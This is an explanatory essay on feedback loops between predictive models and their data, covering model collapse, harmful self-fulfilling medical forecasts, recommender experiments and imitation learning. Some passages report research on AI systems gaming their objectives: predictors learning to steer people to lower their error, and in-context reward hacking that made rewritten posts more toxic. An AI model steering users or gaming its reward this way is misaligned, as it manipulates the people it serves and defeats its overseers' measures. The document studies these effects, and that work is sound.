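The ranking can also fail if feedback differs between videos. Suppose one video has quality 1 and feedback 0.2, and another has quality 0.8 and feedback 0.6, perhaps because its title attracts more clicks when the video is near the top. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 0.8/0.4 = 2, so the worse video is ranked higher. By Hardt's formula, a penalty above 1.2 would correct the order, but the platform would have to know that a penalty was needed.

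If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the ranking by quality for positive feedback of any strength, provided the strength is the same for all videos. When 90% of a click comes from the video's position and 10% from its quality, a measure of the gap between predictions and quality shrinks by at least 10% a round, so it falls to a tenth within about 22 rounds.

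These results assume that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model and either stays the same or settles down. They don't cover a video platform where creators start making whatever the model favours, because quality then responds to the model, much as expectations respond to policy in the Lucas critique. Hardt also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data. The invented hospital's model breaks that assumption in its first year, when it stops all treatment.

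A stable signal may also be misleading. If the hospital's doctors ignored the model and kept giving the treatment to the sickest patients, the link between treatment and death would be stable. Retraining would converge to that link, and the treatment would still look harmful.

### Drift and accumulated errors

The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies data that come partly from people who respond to the model and partly from an outside source that doesn't. The outside data weaken the feedback. If they make up half of the total, retraining can tolerate twice as much sensitivity to the model. But if the outside source keeps changing, the stable model changes too, and retraining has to track it.

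Lee and Zrnic simulated retraining on data a model has influenced, using credit records in which some borrowers adjusted their finances to get a better score. A larger share of outside data helped retraining when the group it came from stayed the same, but made the results worse when that group changed at random every round.

Regular changes can be just as harmful. Suppose a signal is +1 in summer and −1 in winter, the outcome equals the signal plus half the forecast, and a company retrains its model every six months on the latest season. Retraining converges to a cycle in which every forecast has the wrong sign. In winter, the model trained on summer data forecasts +2/3, but the outcome is −2/3. In summer, the model trained on winter data forecasts −2/3, but the outcome is +2/3.

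Feedback also makes statistical errors last longer. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an error in one model changes the data for the next, so the usual margins of error are too narrow. In Hardt's setting, each round adds new sampling error and carries over b times the old error. With b = 0.9, the variance eventually reaches 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.3 times that of a single round, so a correct margin would be 2.3 times as wide as the usual one. Gao and colleagues found this problem in several experiments, including one with a self-training system that decides which language model should answer each question.

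### Language models trained on model-written text

Language models can influence their successors through the text they write. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that this could lead to model collapse, in which each generation loses more of the original distribution. Rare content disappears first, and eventually the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

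A model retrained on its own output can lose information through sampling alone. In an example from *RAG Collapse* (2026), we roll a fair die ten times and then make a new die that matches the results. If no 2 came up, the new die can never show a 2, and neither can any later die made from its rolls. At least one number will be missing from the first ten rolls about 73% of the time. Language models can also lose information because a network can't represent the data exactly, or because training doesn't find the best fit.

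Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and then trained each new generation on text generated by the one before. Perplexity on real text, which is lower when a model predicts better, was 34 for the model trained on the original data. It rose by 20 to 28 points in later models trained only on generated text. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

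These results describe an extreme case, because developers don't normally throw away all their human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. But training on all the data takes more compute each generation. According to the summary of earlier work in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026), models still get slowly worse if each generation trains on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data.

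Even without any human text, total collapse could take a very long time. *Position* (2025) notes that in the simplest model, such as the die example, the expected number of generations before total collapse grows in proportion to the sample size. It concludes that total collapse is almost no threat at present. Rare facts can still vanish quickly. If a fact appears once in a million sentences and each generation trains on 100,000 sentences, there is about a 90% chance that the next generation's training data won't include it.

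The latest experiments confirm that training only on a predecessor's text harms a model. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five generations of such training with the same amount of further training on fresh human text, to separate the effect of synthetic data from that of longer training. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times that of the comparison model for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for the larger Gemma-2-2B.

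Gupte and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that researchers can interpret. Autoencoders fitted to the original model described later generations less and less well. Refitting them mostly fixed this, but in Pythia the information about a given topic remained spread over more features than before. Anyone who monitors a model through a few such features would therefore have to recheck them after each round of retraining.

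### How much human text is enough?

Hardt applies the same idea to language models, with human text as the stable signal. If a share h of each new training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, each round multiplies the gap between the model and human text by 1 − h. With 10% human text, the gap halves in about seven rounds. The gap still closes if the share of human text shrinks over time, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast.

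If developers instead keep all the old synthetic text, the errors of early models stay in the pool and the gap closes far more slowly. Halving the gap eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as there have been so far when 10% of each addition is human text, and four times as many when 50% is.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) is less optimistic. It cites evidence that small, fixed shares of human text don't stop collapse, and argues that more is needed than earlier work implied. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Hardt assumes unlimited data, which excludes the sampling errors that make the die lose its numbers. A small share of human text can keep those errors from growing forever and still leave a poor model. With 10% human text, the errors carry over as they do with feedback of 0.9, and their variance settles at about 5.3 times that of a model trained on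 human text alone. With 1%, it settles at about 50 times.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing in clean data reduces collapse for many simple kinds of model. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reports that real data also counteracted drift in its own study, and describes a second defence, filtering synthetic text before training on it. If people or a reward model select which outputs to keep, repeated training moves the model towards the kinds of output they select. A good filter, such as running a program to see whether it works, adds information that the model didn't have, but a bad filter reinforces the filter's own mistakes.

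New human text may also become less independent of the models. If half of what people write repeats chatbot answers they have read, a training set with 10% human text contains only 5% independent text. Even a supply of fully independent human text would only bring the model back to predicting human text well, including any misleading statistics that people often repeat.

Keeping old data makes sense for language models because the oldest text is the least affected by models. At the invented hospital, however, the old records are misleading, so pooling them with the new ones delays the correction. If the model instead used only the latest available death rate for each group, then after one year without treatment it would compare 40% for untreated patients with the old 37% for treated ones and start treating everybody. The death rate would fall to 25%, and the mistake would have caused 95 deaths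 instead of 285.

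## Can a forecast do harm by making itself true?

After a year of using its model, the invented hospital has one warning sign: the model forecast that 24% of untreated patients would die, and 40% did. But hospitals more often check discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients from low risk to high, and a model can look better on that measure because it has done harm.

### A harmful model with a rising score

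*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, gives the example of a cancer centre that treats all its end-stage patients with radiotherapy but wants to cut back because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and gives the therapy only to patients with good forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get it. But their tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre is now withholding the therapy from the patients it helped.

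Suppose the centre has 1,000 patients, half with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing kind:

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 60% (treated) | 60% (treated) |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 40% (treated) | 20% (untreated) |
| Survivors per thousand | 500 | 400 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC is the usual measure of discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When a model gives only two different forecasts, the AUC is the average of two shares, as the paper's appendix shows. Here they are the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of the dead who had fast-growing ones:

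Before: (300/500 + 300/500)/2 = 0.60

After: (300/400 + 400/600)/2 = 0.71

Using the model caused 100 extra deaths per thousand people. Its score rose because all of those deaths were in the group it had already ranked lower.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved when this happens in a simple setting. Doctors used to treat either all patients or none, and the model leads them to treat only one of two groups. The mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's care changes, so the AUC rises if the two groups' outcomes move apart and falls if they move closer together. If everyone used to get a helpful treatment and the patients with poor forecasts lose it, the AUC always rises. In the paper's simulations, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

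A helpful model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose that among 1,000 patients not taking a heart drug, half have a 30% risk of a heart attack and half have a 10% risk. A model identifies the high-risk half, who then take the drug, and their risk falls to 15%. This prevents 75 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer together. A hospital that judged both models by AUC would withdraw this one and keep the harmful one.

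Calibration is more informative. The cancer model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. The heart model forecast a 30% risk of heart attack, but only 15% of patients had one. Both models have lost their calibration, and if nothing else changed at the same time, the direction of the error shows which one did harm.

The paper proves that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where the treatment doesn't affect the outcome. It concludes that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions. This conclusion goes too far, because if the centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival and calibration would have stayed the same and 500 patients would have avoided the side effects.

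Retraining removes the forecast errors that would have signalled harm. A cancer model retrained on the new records forecasts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which is accurate as long as the centre leaves those tumours untreated. The model is performatively stable and well calibrated, but still harmful.

Individual records can't reveal the harm either. Suppose doctors withdraw life support from a patient because of a poor forecast, and she dies. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes cases where the forecast changed the outcome from cases where it changed only how the outcome came about. With treatment, she might have lived, or she might have died a few days later anyway. Her record would look the same in both cases, so doctors can't learn from it whether the forecast was right.

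*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients who were treated despite a poor forecast. Such patients would be useful evidence, but doctors probably choose to treat those who seem stronger than their forecasts suggest. Their survival would then overstate how much treatment could help other patients with poor forecasts.

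### Models that spoil their own data

A model can also damage its training data by working well. If it warns that a patient is likely to die and doctors save her, her record links her danger signs to survival. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated this with data on 130,000 patients from two American hospital systems.

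In their retraining test, they divided one hospital's intensive-care records into ten periods. They trained a model on one period to predict deaths and simulated its use in the next. For a chosen share of correctly predicted deaths, they changed the record from "died" to "survived", as if the warning had saved the patient. Then they retrained the model and repeated the process. They always set the alarm to catch 90% of deaths.

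When only 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, one round of retraining reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity fell from 44% to 27%, which means false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per hundred survivors.

Saved patients may not explain the whole drop in specificity. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 60% when the model had no influence, 48% when 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, and 41% when half of them did. Saving ten times as many patients therefore lowered specificity by only 7 more points. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect some patients whom the model had correctly cleared, so it changed 1% of those records from "survived" to "died".

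Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model classes half of the other 900 as low-risk. Neglect of these low-risk patients then causes four or five more deaths, about as many as the warnings prevent when 5% of them work. The patients who die of neglect had looked healthy, so the model has to issue many more warnings to keep catching 90% of deaths.

The damage can spread to other models. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that uses one model to prevent kidney injury and later trains another to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. If half of the first model's correct warnings worked, 185 of those deaths were no longer in the data, and the new model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%.

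According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after being retrained once. Two models used at the same time reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, because acting on one model's forecast changes the patient's condition before anyone uses the other's.

Recording which patients' care a model had influenced, or leaving those patients out of the training data, reduced the loss only partly. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports that the researchers still want hospitals to keep such records, because without them nobody can measure a model's effect. The size of the effect in real hospitals remains unclear, because the researchers chose how often warnings would work.

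### Evidence from policing and social media

In 2013 the Chicago police used a statistical model of who had been arrested with whom to list the 426 people at the highest estimated risk of involvement in gun violence. Local commanders decided what to do about the people on the list. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared these people with similar people who were not on the list. Listed people were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases.

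If so, the list could look more accurate than it was. Suppose people on the list commit ten shootings, and a similar group off the list also commits ten. The police normally solve three in ten, but six in ten when the culprit is on the list. Arrest counts would then make the people on the list seem twice as dangerous. However, the police may have caught the right people in some of the extra arrests. People also weren't assigned to the list at random, so those on it may have differed from the comparison group in ways that the matching missed.

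Better evidence that an algorithm can change the people whose behaviour it records comes from a randomised experiment on the social network X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. In all, 4,965 people completed the study. The effects appeared among the 1,206 who had used the chronological feed before:

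| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Find the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Have an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

The last row covers only the 556 users for whom the researchers could collect a list of followed accounts. The algorithm did not measurably change which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other one.

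Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues say this is partly because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. This may also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects.

A recommender that learns from whom people follow would therefore keep learning from choices it had influenced. The experiment does not show that X's algorithm changed users to predict them better, or that they became easier to predict.

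### Can a predictor learn to steer?

A system that predicts clicks can raise its accuracy by learning what people like, or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied which kinds of training lead a system to change people. They call an incentive hidden if training does not teach the model a behaviour that would improve its score, and revealed if training does teach it.

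In the simplest test, a model forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is 0. But if the model forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 in the next round. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but if the first number normally has a variance of 1, it reduces the expected squared error in the next round by 1.

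Models trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model to reduce its current error, almost never did this, because the benefit comes one round later and the method doesn't link it to the forecast that caused it. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many models learn side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Forecasts above 0.5 became common, especially in large populations, even though error was measured the same way. A model that happened to make its own next round easier scored better and was more likely to be copied.

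In another test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns it half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns it a whole point more in the next. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect. But it often cooperated when trained with population-based training. An agent trained by Q-learning, a common method that estimates each action's value from past rewards, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even though no selection between models took place.

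The Q-learning agent made the same mistake as the hospital's model. It tended to repeat its actions, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too. Rewards in those rounds were high because of the previous choice, which was a confounder, but the agent attributed them to the current choice.

Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with context swapping, which moves each model to a different copy of the environment after every round. If a model makes the next round easier, the benefit goes to the model that replaces it. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although up to 20% of choices were still cooperative when there were only ten models and selection was very frequent.

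Context swapping didn't work in a more realistic simulation of a news site. In this simulation, showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic, and readers who dislike the top article visit less. Over 20 runs, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Krueger and colleagues built these effects on readers into the simulation, so the results show that selection can amplify them but don't measure how strong they are on a real site.

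A language model that learns to predict old text has no opportunity to make its forecasts come true, because they can't change the text. Selection after deployment can create that opportunity. If a company tries several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that brings people back most often, it favours versions that change people's habits, even if nobody trained any version to do so.

### When several forecasts would all be right

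Even if a model has no incentive to steer, accuracy may not determine what it should forecast. Suppose a widely trusted model publishes a probability that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 50%, depositors leave their money in the bank, and it fails 2% of the time. If the figure is 50% or more, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails 98% of the time. Publishing either 2% or 98% makes that forecast exactly right. Both forecasts also have the same average squared error, 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196.

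A small change can break the tie in favor of the harmful forecast. If a panic made failure 99.5% certain, a forecast of 99.5% would have an average error of only 0.005. A model chosen for the lowest error would then give that forecast and cause the panic. With ordinary retraining, the result depends instead on the model's starting forecast. If it starts low, the bank survives and the model keeps forecasting 2%, but if it starts high, the model settles on 98%.

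Economists have long debated whether public forecasts can be accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast could make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts can influence an outcome and still match it on average. Perdomo shows that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently, however people react to them, as long as the outcomes stay within known limits and the forecasts are allowed to be partly random.

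He also proves that calibrated forecasts can be as bad as possible by the usual measure of error. Suppose an event always happens with exactly the probability that the model announces. A forecast of 50% is calibrated, but its average squared error is 0.25, the highest possible here. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would have no error. Someone who compared any of these forecasts with the results would find nothing wrong, and couldn't tell from the comparison whether the event was a good one.

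### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a possible solution called the counterfactual oracle. Each time the system answers a question, a random draw decides whether to hide the answer. A program later scores the hidden answers against what happened, while answers that people read don't count towards the system's score. The system therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. If the bank fails 3% of the time when no forecast appears, the best answer is 3%, and the forecast of 98% would score worse on average.

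Forecasts that assume nobody will react to them work well as warnings. A forecast of 10,000 flu cases is useful even if it leads people to get vaccinated and only 4,000 fall ill. But a health ministry can't use that forecast to work out how many cases to expect after the announcement, or which response would work best.

The method also doesn't correct for confounding. While the invented hospital's forecasts stay hidden, doctors choose whom to treat as they always have, so the best-scoring forecasts are still 37% for treated patients and 24% for untreated ones. If the draw hides one answer in 100, 10,000 questions yield only 100 scored answers, and people have to do without those. Hiding the oracle's answer also isn't enough if other forecasts are public. If another model publishes a forecast of 98%, the bank may fail even if nobody reads the oracle's answer.

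### Changing the scoring rule

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues asked in 2023 whether a better scoring rule could make accurate forecasts the most rewarding ones. Ordinary rules such as squared error reward honesty only if the forecast has no influence. For the coins that respond to their forecasts, the model with the lowest loss forecasts 83.3% heads, but the coins then land heads 76.7% of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for events with two possible outcomes and limited influence, some rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as we like. This is impossible in general for events with three or more outcomes.

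We can see how this works with the coins. Many scoring rules come from a convex function G. If the model forecasts a probability q and the true probability is p, the average score is

G(q) + G′(q) × (p − q)

Without influence, the highest score comes from q = p. For the coins, the forecast changes the true probability to p = 0.6 + 0.2q. If G(q) is e^(Kq), setting the derivative of the score to zero gives

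q = 0.75 + 0.25/K

With K = 10, the best forecast is 77.5%, and the coins land heads 75.5% of the time. The error is two percentage points, compared with almost seven under squared error, and a larger K reduces it further.

But the new rule is dangerous for the bank. An accurate forecast scores G(q), which rises steeply with q, so forecasting a 98% chance of failure scores far higher than forecasting a 2% chance. Using e^(−Kq) instead would favour the 2% forecast. The rule makes forecasts accurate, but whoever chooses it also chooses, perhaps without realising it, which outcome the model will favour.

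### Predictors without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025. One part of it would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own. It could estimate whether another AI's planned action would cause harm, so that a separate rule could block the action.

A predictor without goals has no reason to prefer either panic or calm, and both bank forecasts would be accurate if released. The abstaining predictor that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues described in 2026 offers a way to choose by comparing the harm from releasing an answer with the harm from staying silent. Suppose the bank fails 3% of the time without a forecast, and a forecast may raise that risk by at most five percentage points. The system withholds the 98% forecast because releasing it would raise the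 risk by 95 points. It allows the 2% forecast, which would lower the risk by one point.

To do this, the predictor has to know how depositors would react to a forecast it has never released. Records of earlier, reassuring forecasts may not contain that information, for the same reason that old inflation data don't show how people will respond to a new policy. Somebody also has to decide what counts as harm, which is easy when a bank fails but harder when a forecast would move votes from one party to another.

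### Feedback without retraining

Language models can set off feedback loops within a single deployment, because the results of their earlier actions come back to them as text. Alexander Pan and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 and called it in-context reward hacking. In one experiment, a model that could see its earlier versions repeatedly rewrote Twitter posts to make them more engaging. The posts became more engaging, but also more toxic. Testing each post separately could miss this, because every version may be only slightly more toxic than the one before.

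Editing a model's context, as Gumaan did to reduce repeated mistakes, is enough only when all the feedback reaches the model through that context. If the model's posts have already changed what its readers want, clearing the context won't undo that change, and the next engagement figures will still reflect the earlier posts.

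## Does learning by acting supply what passive training lacks?

A model can also benefit from influencing its own data. In the three-card game, a model that retrained on its own winning games learned to play almost perfectly, because those games showed what followed from its own moves. Two common ways of training agents also use data that the model's actions help produce. In one, an expert corrects the model in situations that its own actions led to. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a score for the result and adjusts.

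### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a model learns to drive by copying recordings of a good driver, and makes a mistake in 1% of steps. A mistake takes the car off the road. The good driver never left the road, so the recordings contain nothing about getting back, and the model stays off the road for the rest of the drive. A second model makes mistakes just as often but has learned to return within two steps. The table gives the average number of steps that each spends off the road:

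| Length of drive | No recovery | Recovery within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.5 | at most 0.2 |
| 20 steps | 2.0 | at most 0.4 |
| 40 steps | 7.2 | at most 0.8 |
| 100 steps | 37.2 | at most 2 |

Without recovery, doubling the length of a short drive nearly quadruples the time off the road. The model has twice as many chances to leave the road, and about twice as much time left to spend there when it does. In general, a model that errs with probability e in the expert's own situations can lose on the order of e × T² over T steps, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain. Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works in rounds:

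1. Train the model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

With DAgger, the extra loss is at most about u × T × e, where e is the best available model's error rate on the collected situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the driving example, u is 2.

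The guarantee holds only if the expert can say what to do in any situation the model reaches, a model of the chosen kind can copy her well in all those situations, and the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to u × T. It improves on the guarantee for plain copying only if mistakes can be repaired. If the road runs along a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. Giving a simple copying model more laps by a human player didn't reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap, the model no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the copying model often got stuck against obstacles, since the expert program always jumped from further back and so never showed how to get free. DAgger helped much less in handwriting recognition,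 where the model's earlier guesses are only a small part of its input, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

### When copying is enough

The e × T² figure assumes a fixed error rate per step, however long the recordings are. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) fix the number of recordings and study copying with the logarithmic loss, which language models also train on. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the model applies one rule at every step, the chance of making any mistake in a run depends on the number of recordings, not their length. The loss in performance then grows only in proportion to T, and without further assumptions, asking the expert for corrections can't improve on this. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had already proved that asking for corrections doesn't help in the worst case.

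These results assume that the model can represent the expert's rule exactly. That is unlikely for the racing game, where the model was a linear function of a small, blurred image, or for a small language model that copies a much larger one. Foster and colleagues also expect corrections to help in practice, and think current theory is too coarse to explain when they do. So compounding error isn't inevitable, but a designer can't assume that it won't happen.

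Recent work suggests that learning by acting helps software agents. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to fix bugs in real code. At each turn, a random draw decided whether the small model or a larger teacher acted, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The small model learned from the action the teacher would have taken at every turn. It then solved 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 23.4% after plain copying and 7.7% before either kind of training.

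Another of their measurements supports the explanation. They compared a 4-billion-parameter student's choices with the teacher's in situations the student itself had reached. With plain copying, the difference fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, let the student start each task and switched to the expert at a random turn. Training the student on the expert's part of each run gave a relative improvement of 13% to 14% over training it on complete expert runs. The gain is a few percentage points, and differences in how a model is tested can change its score by as much. One rival model solved 36.4% of the problems in their tests but 40.2% in its makers' tests.

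They also found that training the student on its own successful attempts could make it much worse, even though the same procedure worked in the three-card game. Some of those attempts contained long loops in which the student read a file piece by piece, and training reinforced the loops along with the behavior that led to success.

### What reinforcement learning adds

An expert's corrections still teach the model what the expert would do. Reinforcement learning instead makes the model's own high-scoring choices more likely. Those choices depend only on the model's input and on chance, so a hidden fact such as severity can influence them only through that input. The resulting data are therefore interventional for the training environment.

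If the invented hospital's model had treated one patient in ten at random instead of none, its records would probably have shown within a year that the treatment saves lives.

Learning by acting doesn't remove every source of confusion. The Q-learning agent that kept cooperating learned entirely from its own actions, yet it misjudged which actions earned its rewards. What a model learns also depends on how its actions are scored. Many chatbots train on people's ratings of their answers. These ratings show how an answer affects the person rating it. From ratings alone, a model can learn what medical advice people approve of, but not whether the advice works.

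Today's leading agents combine passive pretraining on text with reinforcement learning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, the horizon was about an hour on mostly software tasks. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours for public models on harder tasks with checkable answers, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

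Such agents clearly predict the effects of many of their own actions well, since they could not complete a day of programming otherwise. But the figure may make them seem more reliable than they are, because it is measured at a 50% success rate. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less.

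Software is a favourable case for learning by acting. An agent can change a line of code, run the tests and see the result within seconds, and it can do this millions of times without hurting anyone. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because good results are hard to define or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research.

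### What a robust agent must have learned

If an agent copes well with many changes to its environment, does it need a causal model to do so, or could it manage with good habits? Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that it must have learned at least an approximate causal model. Their measure of success is regret, the difference between what an agent's decisions earn on average and what the best possible decisions would earn. The theorem has four main assumptions:

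- The agent makes a decision that doesn't influence the environment, such as a diagnosis or a bet.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent has low regret under every local intervention on the environment's variables, including hidden ones, and under random mixtures of these interventions. A local intervention sets a variable, or changes it by a rule that ignores all the others.
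- The agent knows which intervention has taken place. This makes its task easier, so the theorem also covers agents that manage without being told.

Under these assumptions, for almost all environments, we can use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that affects its payoff. The reconstruction is exact if the agent's decisions are optimal. If the agent has a small regret, the errors are at most proportional to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

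The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches its bet. In the panel of lights, for example, A switches on B and B switches on C, with some errors. An agent that can't see the panel bets on whether C is on, and wins 1 point if it is right. We tell it that we will force A on with probability q, and otherwise force C off. If forcing A on makes C come on with probability p, then C is on with probability q × p overall, and the agent should bet that C is on when q × p exceeds 1/2.

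We raise q until the agent changes its bet. If it changes at q = 0.676, then p = 1/(2 × 0.676) = 0.74, which is correct for this wiring. In the fork, where A affects nothing, p is 0.5 and the agent would never have a reason to prefer "on". The agent's bets therefore let us distinguish two wirings that nobody could tell apart by watching the lights.

Similar bets show that C comes on with probability 0.8 when we force B on and 0.2 when we force B off. This also gives the strength of the link from A to B, although the agent never bets on B:

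P(B on | do(A on)) = (0.74 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.9

If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.02 points, it may change its bet slightly too early or too late. We would then get a value of p between about 72.5% and 75.5%.

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret. But their theorem doesn't show how to obtain such a model. If the training data and the learner's built-in assumptions leave the causal links undetermined, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these interventions. The invented hospital's model, which had no information about severity, has no such guarantee however well it forecasts.

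The theorem leaves out agents whose actions change the environment, the case that matters most for deployment, though Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to them. In 2025 Richens and three other researchers proved a related result for such agents, assuming that the agent observes the full state of its environment and can achieve many goals that take several steps. They give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways, such as making a lamp come on more than 70 times in 100 button presses, or at most 70 times. Its choice shows which it expects to be easier, and repeating this with other thresholds gives an estimate of the probability that a press turns on the lamp. The estimates improve as the goals get longer. An agent that plans only one step ahead doesn't need a model of these probabilities.

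The model in the 2025 result is weaker than a causal diagram. It gives the probability of each next state after each of the agent's actions, but it needn't show how the parts of the environment affect one another, so its predictions could become wrong when someone else alters one of those parts.

Both theorems assume an agent that already succeeds in a very wide range of situations, which makes them less surprising than they first appear. An agent that bets well under every intervention has in effect already answered the questions we would want a causal model to answer. The proofs also concern only what we can infer from behaviour. A huge table listing the best bet for every intervention would meet their assumptions, so the theorems don't show how a neural network stores what it has learned.

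Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which researchers looked inside a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. When they edited that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training data. The model had learned passively, as had Lampinen's agents, which learned how to experiment from an expert's records.

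Neither theorem shows that any particular agent is robust. A test can include only some of the possible interventions, and an agent that passes may have learned only the links that those interventions involve. The theorems also don't show that an agent's causal model covers changes it has never faced. For example, someone who bets well no matter how we force the lights could still lose if an electrician added a new wire from A to C.

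### When knowledge doesn't reach behaviour

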